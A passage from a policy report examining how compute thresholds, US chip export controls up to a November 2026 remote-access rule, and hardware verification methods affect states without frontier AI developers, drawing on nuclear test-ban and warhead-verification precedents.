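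Scher and colleagues would slow this process by restricting research. Their draft bans work on training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or cut the compute they need, and it bans the design of more efficient AI chips. Each member state would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. These duties don't depend on chips, so they would bind even a country with one good computer science department and no data centre, which no compute threshold could reach. The drafters expect the burden to be light, because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. If they are right, many small states would have no such researchers to supervise.

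In 2025, Epoch AI projected that 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, because developers keep buying more compute. A regulator that keeps its threshold fixed must therefore supervise a growing number of models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch concludes that regulators must either cope with the large numbers or raise the threshold.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A government that wants to supervise only the most capable models has a reason to raise the threshold every year or two, and low-compute states would stay exempt. A coalition that wants to prevent anyone from gaining a certain capability has to lower it, which gradually binds those states too. A state asked to sign an agreement would need to know the drafters' aim, because a threshold that exempts it at signing could bind it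 five years later.

Training thresholds also do not count inference, the compute a model uses to answer, and raising or lowering the threshold cannot fix this. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it replies, as OpenAI did with its o-series models. Two models with identical training compute can therefore differ considerably in ability, depending on how much compute each may use per answer. Epoch could not estimate the training compute of models that use this extra inference from their test scores, because the earlier relationship between training compute and scores may not hold for them.

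Scher and colleagues accept that their draft relies on training compute and would become less effective if this trend continued. In 2025 they judged that the limits would probably be enough if governments adopted them soon, but not once a model existed that was catastrophically dangerous just to run.

European law has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model that is below 10²⁵ FLOP. That power depends on criteria that the Commission has been slow to produce. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given the criteria lower priority in its work for 2026.

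The shift to inference doesn't necessarily help states without chips, since running a model for longer also takes compute. It may help countries with a moderate amount of compute, where a firm could download a published model and improve its answers by running it longer on a local cluster, without crossing a training threshold. An agreement that limited only training would not restrict that firm.

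### What states without a frontier developer do instead

Schwab and colleagues studied how the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions regulate general-purpose AI built by foreign firms. The 19 include Brazil, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. By published estimates, no developer based in any of the jurisdictions studied had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of July 2026. France counts as having no frontier developer on this test, although Epoch places two of Mistral's models above the EU's compute threshold. The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 laws, official guidance documents, strategies and bills, and sorted them by whether they dealt with risk assessment, model testing, bans or incident reporting.

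Almost no jurisdiction has copied the compute threshold. Only the EU and South Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model itself, and their compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or something like it, the other 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a system produces. "Generative AI" is the most common term. Legislators elsewhere who have borrowed from the AI Act have mostly taken its separate list of high-risk uses.

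The duties usually fall on whoever sells, buys or uses a system. Japan's government tests generative AI before buying it and again after a major update, so the rules bind firms that want public contracts. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the banks it licenses to have outside experts review their AI suppliers every year. Brazil's electoral court regulates people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and India's rules on online content apply to the platforms that carry it. Bans follow the same pattern, with 90 of the 127 in the study forbidding a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 a result.

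Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the limits of these governments' authority. The governments cannot license or tax a developer in California, but they already supervise banks, courts, broadcasters and their own suppliers. A state can write rules for these bodies without chips, a data centre or an estimate of anyone's training compute. Several governments acting together might also influence developers by demanding the same evidence from every seller.

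The first drawback is that existing rules still apply only to the events they were written for. A bank's duty to report fraud applies when there is fraud, so nobody might be required to report an AI failure that caused no fraud, data leak or service outage. A bigger problem is that only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision. Outside the EU, the researchers found no developer under a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. However, these figures may understate the force of some rules. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and an Emirati bank that ignored its central bank would risk its licence.

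Bills drafted in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would place duties on developers, and none uses a compute threshold to decide who is covered. None had passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

The sample provides little evidence about the poorest countries. The researchers chose the jurisdictions for their regional spread and influence, and partly for the languages the team could read. None is a low-income country, and the only small island state is Singapore, which is rich. Governments with fewer officials and smaller markets than Kenya's probably have even fewer rules, and less power to make a foreign developer follow them.

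Rules on sale and use also take effect only after someone has trained the model. Kenya could use them to stop a bank from relying on an unsafe system, but not to stop a foreign company from training a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The harm from such a weapon might reach Kenya even if the model was never sold there.

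## Chip export controls and who gets to buy

Compute thresholds apply to people who train large models. Chip export controls apply earlier, when someone tries to buy the chips. The most important controls come from the United States, which began in October 2022 by trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The set of countries whose buyers need American permission has changed several times since then. In November 2026 it included five countries that are neither US adversaries nor under an American arms embargo.

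### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips to cover mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. The strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, plus some lower-scoring chips that are very fast for their size. Nvidia's A100 from 2020 scores 4,992, just above the threshold.

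Under the first version of the rules, restrictions also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and legally sold the modified chips to China. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition as part of a package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) described as closing loopholes. The package also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries besides China, including several in the Middle East.

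Under a licence requirement, the exporter applies to the bureau, naming the buyer and the intended use, and the bureau approves, refuses or attaches conditions. Shipping without a licence is an offence. The buyer's government has no formal role in the process. The requirement also covers resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a Malaysian firm that sells its servers to another local company may need a US licence.

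TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a law covering only goods leaving the United States would not reach them. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips made abroad if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment to make them, as every leading chip factory does. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. Since November 2026, chip designers in countries that need a licence have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A start-up in São Paulo that designed its own AI chip could therefore have trouble getting a factory to make it.

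### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with looser or stricter terms depending on the country.

| Countries | Terms |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Australia, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members | No licence for buyers who met security conditions |
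| Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Haiti and South Sudan | Almost no sales |
| Everywhere else | A national cap of 790 million TPP |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's analysis, puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs and adds that a government could double it by making certain commitments to Washington. The list of favoured destinations that JD Supra reproduced leaves out Poland, Portugal and 15 other EU members, as well as India, Singapore and Switzerland.

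Companies could exceed the national cap if Washington approved them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, firms with the highest status had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the favoured countries and could put just under 7% in any one country outside them. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would have let Google alone install nearly 350,000 in Malaysia. Local companies without special status would have had to share the national cap of 50,000. Companies with headquarters in most other countries could apply for a lesser status allowing up to 320,000 GPUs through 2027.

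Small orders were exempt, so a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence (Faegre Drinker 2025), or about 1,700 H100s. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, those chips would have cost more than $50 million, which few organisations in a low-income country could have spent. Filling the national cap would have cost about $1.6 billion. The caps were a problem for countries with big plans, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, but hardly constrained Kenya or Fiji.

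The dispute over the rule followed disagreements that the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, had described in December 2024 after dozens of interviews in Washington, Abu Dhabi, Bangalore, Riyadh and elsewhere. Some people wanted to keep advanced chips within a small group of allies. They argued that a host government could steal a model or seize a data centre, and that more countries at the frontier would make the race more reckless. Others wanted to sell widely before Chinese firms did. They pointed out that controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors, and that Saudi Arabia, when it had trouble buying American chips, invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A third group wanted to use chips as a bargaining tool, including for safety standards.

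One argument for selling chips widely was that it would help keep other countries involved in American-led work on AI safety. India and the UAE had begun to take part, and the Carnegie analysis reported a fear that they would lose interest if Washington restricted the chips they saw as central to their economic plans. The people making this forecast mostly opposed the controls, and the caps never applied for long enough to test it.

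Exporters had 120 days to comply with the rule. In May 2025, shortly before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The caps therefore never limited anyone's purchases, although they stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

### Deals with individual governments

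The administration then dealt with countries largely one at a time. This approach led to the UAE's campus and its licence exemption for approved firms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to promote "full-stack" exports, in which a group of American companies offers a foreign buyer chips, cloud services, models and applications as one package.

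Even policy towards China became more flexible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications to sell H200-class chips to China. The H200 is a successor to the H100 with more memory.

Bargaining suited the Gulf states, which have capital, energy and strategic importance, but countries without these have less to offer. The Diffusion Rule would at least have allowed every unembargoed country the same 50,000 chips and the same exemption for small orders, whatever its relations with Washington. A package of American services could be useful to a poorer government, perhaps more useful than chips that nobody there could run, but it would make that government a customer of one group of suppliers.

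### The rule of November 2026

The next general rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, came suddenly in mid-November 2026 and took effect within days. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Reports had linked Nvidia to $12 billion in deals with Megaspeed, the nominally Singaporean company that rented servers to Chinese firms, and some of the chips in those deals may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

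The rule has two main controls. One depends on the country to which a chip is going, and the other on who will use it. Together with the older rules, they give this position in December 2026:

| Buyer of advanced AI chips | American licence |
|---|---|
| A local firm in Kenya, Argentina or France | Not needed |
| A non-American firm in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needed |
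| An American-owned firm in one of those five countries | Not needed if the exporter reports the sale |
| An approved firm in the UAE | Not needed |
| A local firm in Egypt or Pakistan | Needed |
| A firm with headquarters in China, wherever it puts the chips | Needed |
| A data centre in any country that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Needed |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. Running constantly at half speed, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and 10²⁵ FLOP in ten months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips at one foreign site to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about three months, but it could not train a current frontier model there. Since the limit is on total performance, it would allow only about 380 chips if each were twice as fast as an H100.

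The limit applies to companies from all the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, though China is the obvious target. Linked data centres count as one site, so an operator cannot split a customer's work between them to stay under the limit. The limit also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

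Foreign governments have reason to care about compliance too. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting one other senior official. The five governments therefore have something close to a treaty duty to police the chips on their territory, but no treaty in which they could ask for anything in return.

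### How the affected governments responded

No public statement from the five countries suggests that Washington consulted their governments on the text. The rule is "interim final", meaning it takes effect before the public can comment, and the department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that uses the administration's new term for AI, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

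Malaysia's reaction is the clearest evidence that it had no part in drafting the US chip restrictions. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that on 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still seeking clarification about licences and about data centre services for third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. He nonetheless told operators to comply.

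Two weeks later Johari told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule and stop the chips from leaving because it had no proper records of who was importing them. He had asked Washington to "give us a list" of the importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on cooperation the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States, but refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila. Malaysia therefore has some voice through direct talks with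 the president, but it used that voice to negotiate over the consequences of American policy.

Singapore responded more cautiously. Its digital and trade ministries said they were studying the measure, consulting companies and American officials, and looking for ways to give Singaporean businesses trusted access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

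The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complained that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list. It guessed that the reason was a data centre that developers are building at the port of Pecém for TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. China objected on behalf of all five countries and accused Washington of economic coercion, according to Erlich's *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine *Veja*.

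### The evidence on diversion

Washington's stated reason for choosing the five is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to permitted buyers end up with forbidden ones. Diversion does happen on a large scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, more than 800 times the new limit for a single data centre. Malaysia is investigating several entities linked to Megaspeed on suspicion of sending chips to China, and its customs and enforcement agencies are helping to review past shipments, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

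Johari's complaint about missing records supports the American case as well as Malaysia's. If a host government does not know who owns the chips on its territory, it cannot detect a transfer, and only the exporter's government can ask questions before the sale, which the exporter must answer in a licence application.

However, much of what people call diversion was legal. The bureau advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Johor could therefore rent H100s to Alibaba without a licence. Morrison Foerster finds that the new rule makes contestable claims about whether such past arrangements were legal.

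The limit of 12 million TPP covers rental in every country, whether the data centre is in Norway or Indonesia. The five-country licence mainly targets physical smuggling, so it is easiest to defend for Malaysia and Singapore, where Megaspeed operated. For Brazil, there is little public evidence of smuggling, and a TikTok data centre there would be a reason to watch remote access, which the TPP limit already covers.

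The exemption for American-owned companies also needs a justification. Diversion is less likely with these companies because American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, and the large cloud providers have compliance departments. But the exemption covers every company with American headquarters, whatever its record, while a Singaporean bank that wants chips for its own use must apply. Washington could have exempted any buyer that accepted inspections. Some critics conclude that security is a pretext for protecting market share, though a rule can favour domestic firms and still reduce smuggling.

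### Do the controls keep chips away from poor countries?

So far, American chip export controls have not excluded most poor countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Argentina, Chile and Peru need no American licence to buy AI chips, yet none of them had a cloud region with AI chips at the end of 2024. Argentina, Chile and Peru had such regions a year earlier, and American controls cannot explain why they lost them. The global shortage also began before the controls widened. In October 2023, when the licence requirement was still aimed almost entirely at China, the first census found no public cloud GPUs in any low-income country.

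Under the same American rules as Kenya, Malaysia also needed no licence until November 2026, but it attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment after 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia received chips and Kenya did not because Malaysia has other things that data centres need: cheaper and steadier electricity than Kenya's, land next to Singapore, and many customers nearby, including Chinese firms that could not buy chips at home.

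American controls on China created some of the demand for compute in Malaysia, where Chinese firms rented chips partly because they could not legally import them. American policy may therefore have increased Malaysia's compute before restricting it. Operators there now have to replace their Chinese customers or apply for licences to keep them.

Price and power are enough to explain Kenya's position, even without export controls. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million for the chips alone and draw well over a megawatt continuously. To recover the money, the owner would have to keep the cluster busy while facing competitors in America with lower costs.

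The controls do exclude some poor countries by name. The arms-embargoed group in January 2025 included Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Companies there face both the legal barrier and the economic one. The new limit on remote access also applies to them in principle, but it is too high to affect them, since renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $80 million at the World Bank's price of $98 an hour for a virtual machine with eight of the chips.

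Middle-income countries with their own industry lose the most. A Brazilian or Indonesian firm that has the money, electricity and customers may now lack only the licence. American-owned companies can still bring chips into the same countries, so the amount of compute in Brazil may keep growing while the share Brazilians control shrinks.

Unlisted poor countries also have reason to worry that they will be added to the list later. Malaysia could buy freely when its industry was small, but came under the rule once its industry was large and had Chinese customers. A Ghanaian minister planning a data centre cannot know whether Ghana will be on the list when it opens. The power to add countries makes access a little less predictable for every unlisted country, even where nobody is buying yet.

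### Chinese chips and rented compute

In December 2024 the Carnegie analysis judged that a government unhappy to depend on Washington was unlikely to be able to buy chips from China instead in the near term. Many of the chips Chinese factories made were defective, and China could not meet its own needs, so it had few to export. The analysis expected Chinese firms to compete first in inference, which often doesn't need the newest chips, and warned that forecasts about their progress were very uncertain.

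The scale of smuggling suggests that China's chip shortage lasted at least until the end of 2025, since a country that goes to such trouble to import chips is unlikely to have many good ones to sell. Anwar's insistence that Chinese companies may make chips in Malaysia keeps open the option of buying Chinese chips later, but buyers might still be subject to American law. When the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls, because Huawei may have relied on American technology to make them. Buyers would also depend on Beijing, which restricts its own exports when it has a reason to.

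Renting chips is easier than buying them. A Brazilian company that cannot get a licence can still rent H100s from Amazon, in São Paulo or in Virginia, because the new limit on remote access covers only customers from the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. For a university or start-up that needs a few dozen chips for a month, renting is probably better than buying. It is less suitable for a government that wants to keep data under its own control or be sure of supply in a dispute with the United States.

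Rental also depends on American policy. For more than 15 years, foreign data centres could rely on the bureau's opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. The November rule narrowed that opinion without prior consultation and took effect within days of its release. Washington could use the same procedure to set a limit for customers from any other country.

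## Hardware verification and who can check

Compute thresholds and chip export controls both depend on knowing where chips are and how they are being used. In December 2026 Malaysia's government could not say who was importing AI chips into the country. An international agreement would need this information about every member, including those with a motive to mislead. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the work into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones as factories make them, and confirming that monitored chips are used only as the rules allow.

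### Finding the chips that already exist

Each member would declare its chips when an agreement began, and verifiers would then look for undeclared ones. Satellite images are useful because they don't require the observed country's cooperation. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so a building of only 2,000 square metres needs rows of cooling towers normally found beside much larger buildings. The cooling units for 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

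Satellite detection of data centres becomes unreliable below roughly 10 megawatts. This is based on a single test of an image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may detect smaller ones more reliably.

Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to enter a country's airspace. Electricity records can reveal a possible data centre through a heavy load that barely changes between day and night, but local utilities hold those records, and cryptocurrency mines and cold stores have similar load patterns. There are also too many small sites to check. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

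Epoch AI combined satellite images with building permits and company documents to locate the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Ownership is easier to establish. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to a company and attributed another 1.1 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller companies and unknown owners. All these methods work less well when an owner tries to hide a site, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

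How useful satellites are for enforcing a compute ceiling depends on how high the ceiling is. Ten thousand H100s in use half the time perform about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day. They would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ceiling in the proposed agreements, but only 23 days to reach 10²⁵ and less than three days to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors could do much of the policing of the highest ceiling with satellites, but they could not police the lowest this way. Satellite images would also not reveal a cluster of 16 H100s, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

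### Tracking new chips

Inspectors need to search for unregistered chips only once if every chip made afterwards is registered. The concentrated supply chain makes registration easier. An inspectorate could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre. If the system failed, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. The companies that make and design chips hold the best records, but those records get worse with every sale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the buyer, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob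 Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Location checks are one way to keep track of chips after they are sold. Feldgoise and two colleagues examined five kinds: in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Only in-person inspections and one form of geolocation, the ping check, met their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks did.

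A ping check measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip sold to a firm in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a response would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem.

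The checks give only a rough location, but an exporter rarely needs to know more than the country. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, that the cost of running them would be feasible but not trivial, and that policymakers have given too little attention to their weaknesses. It recommends that a third party certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers, which would mean that an organisation accountable to the US government held the data.

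### Confirming what known chips are doing

An agreement that limits training also needs a way to check how each large data centre uses its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chip, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

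Much of the technical work is bookkeeping. The operator of a site keeps a log of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 7 million of those as permitted work, the 200,000 left unexplained would be enough for 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed, just under a ceiling of 10²⁴. A second month with the same gap would take the total over the ceiling. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 97% of the site's chip-hours to enforce a ceiling that low.

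Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. The group could serve users but could not usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors could check these links without seeing any code.

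Most of the technical verification methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Inspectors, cameras and interviews are available now, and Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

| Method | Who can use it now | What Kenya would need to use it |
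|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Intelligence agencies and anyone who buys images | A budget and trained analysts |
| Electricity records | Utilities and their governments | The host state's consent |
| Factory and sales records | Chip makers and designers, and the governments with authority over them | An agreement to share the records |
| Inspections | US officials, for exported chips | A treaty and trained engineers |
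| Ping checks | Chip designers, with their own software | Access to the results |
| Devices on or beside chips | Nobody, in a form that rival states trust | A part in designing and testing them |
| Rerunning declared work | Nobody, between states | A computing site that all sides trust |

### What a low-compute state could learn

Kenya could do some checking itself. A ministry with a few analysts could use Epoch AI's methods to watch the largest data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia and estimate the number of chips from the cooling equipment. It could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions, which is the main thing it would need to know to check a training ban.

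Joining an international inspectorate would let Kenyan engineers inspect data centers. Counting chips and installing cameras requires training but no advanced industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency already recruits inspectors from many countries without nuclear weapons. However, the engineers would work for the inspectorate, and the Kenyan government would benefit only if the inspectorate reported its findings to all members, regardless of who directed it.

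Receiving the raw data gives a government more independence. If Kenya had the chip registers, sensor readings and camera footage, its universities could test the inspectors' conclusions, or it could ask experts in a country it trusts to do so. It would need people able to read the data, and the AI powers would have to agree to release it.

The remaining option is to trust another state's word. Baker and colleagues note that national intelligence is harder for third parties to verify than other evidence. In February 2003 the US government presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it proved wrong. The following month the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Governments without their own spies could compare the two accounts only because the inspectorate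 existed. AI has no similar inspectorate, so a state with little compute would have to rely on whichever power it found more credible.

Researchers working on hardware verification have mostly had the large powers in mind. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other. They add that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips, so fewer governments have to take part. That makes sense as engineering, but a government whose participation is unnecessary has little leverage when it asks for inspection results.

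Baker and colleagues write about states in general, but parts of their plan would suit low-compute states. They limit verification to thousands of chips running for months, which would exclude most universities. They warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also see verified use as a possible replacement for export bans on whole countries. A Brazilian firm could then buy chips if it accepted monitoring, which might suit it better than the licence required by the November 2026 rule.

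*How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility, not how two states would verify each other's enforcement, who would run the system or whether sovereignty would be an obstacle. All three of its tasks could succeed even if only two governments saw the results.

### The test ban's shared network

States without nuclear weapons once had a similar problem. They wanted to know whether the nuclear powers were keeping a promise to stop testing, but those powers owned most of the detection equipment. Sweden considered building a bomb in the 1950s and gave up the idea in the 1960s. It then put money into seismology, because underground explosions send waves through rock much as earthquakes do. Its observatory at Hagfors could record distant tests.

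In 1976 Sweden proposed at the disarmament talks in Geneva that seismologists from any interested country should design a worldwide detection system. The proposal led to the Group of Scientific Experts, which the Swedish seismologist Ola Dahlman chaired from 1982 until it finished its work in 1996. The group had no mandate to negotiate a ban, so it could continue while the superpowers disagreed about one. It ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, with national stations sending their recordings to common data centres. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the mid-1990s, much of the detection system's design was ready.

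The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect seismic waves, some detect sound in the oceans and the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Each signatory can set up a national data centre that receives both the raw recordings and the Vienna centre's analysis. The treaty leaves each member to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

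Kenya hosts a seismic station at Kilimambogo and a sound-detecting station near Nairobi, and Fiji hosts an air-sampling station at Nadi. Neither country could have built a global network, but both supply part of one and are entitled to all of its data. The network was still incomplete when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, but more than 20 stations recorded the explosion, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with an explosion in North Korea.

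The precedent is seriously limited because the treaty has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A provisional body runs the network, and smaller states receive its data. But until the treaty is in force, its rules are not binding and nobody can demand an inspection at a suspected test site.

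Sweden gained its influence because it had expertise and a government willing to fund the work patiently for twenty years. Kenya and Fiji benefited from the result but did not lead its design. A low-compute state that wanted a similar role in AI verification would need engineers who understand data centres, and would have to start years before any treaty talks.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

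The test ban did not require anyone to reveal a weapon's design, but checking disarmament does. If Britain announced that it had dismantled a warhead, a foreign inspector would want proof that the warhead had been real. Detailed measurements of it could reveal how to build one. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain may not help a non-nuclear state such as Norway to make nuclear weapons, and Norway may not accept such help.

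British and Norwegian laboratories began working on this in 2007. In June 2009 they staged the dismantlement of a mock weapon in Norway, with Norwegians as the nuclear state, British staff as the foreign inspectors, and a harmless amount of radioactive cobalt in place of the weapon material. The inspectors followed the container from room to room, using seals and cameras to show that nobody had swapped it. In a second exercise in Britain in 2010, the British hosted and the Norwegians inspected.

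The teams also built an information barrier, a device that measures gamma rays from a closed container to check for a property both sides have agreed on, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. It shows only a green or red light. The host must believe that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must believe that the host has not rigged it, so the two countries designed it together from simple parts that both could examine.

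Norway had no warheads and was not allowed to learn how to make them, yet it helped design and carry out the test. The project remained an experiment, since neither country has used the method on a real warhead under a treaty. Still, the project weakens the argument that only states with a technology can verify promises about it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but they can't detect a training run, so a station in Fiji could not monitor a data centre in Virginia. Any shared monitoring network for AI would have to place its instruments inside the countries it was checking, and those countries could remove them.

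AI secrets are also harder to protect than warhead secrets. A warhead inspector using an information barrier learns one fact about a block of metal, but an AI inspector would need to know which model a developer trained, with which code and data, and whether it passed the required tests. Each of these is valuable. Someone who steals a copy of a trained model has the finished product, whereas someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium. Developers and their governments would resist giving the raw data to 190 national data centres.

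AI chips are also hard to inspect. Norwegian engineers could take apart every component of a gamma-ray detector, but an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its designer keeps the plans secret. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips, and they list comparing a scan of the finished chip with its published design as a research task. China would have little reason to trust a monitoring function that Nvidia had designed, and Kenya would be unable to examine it.

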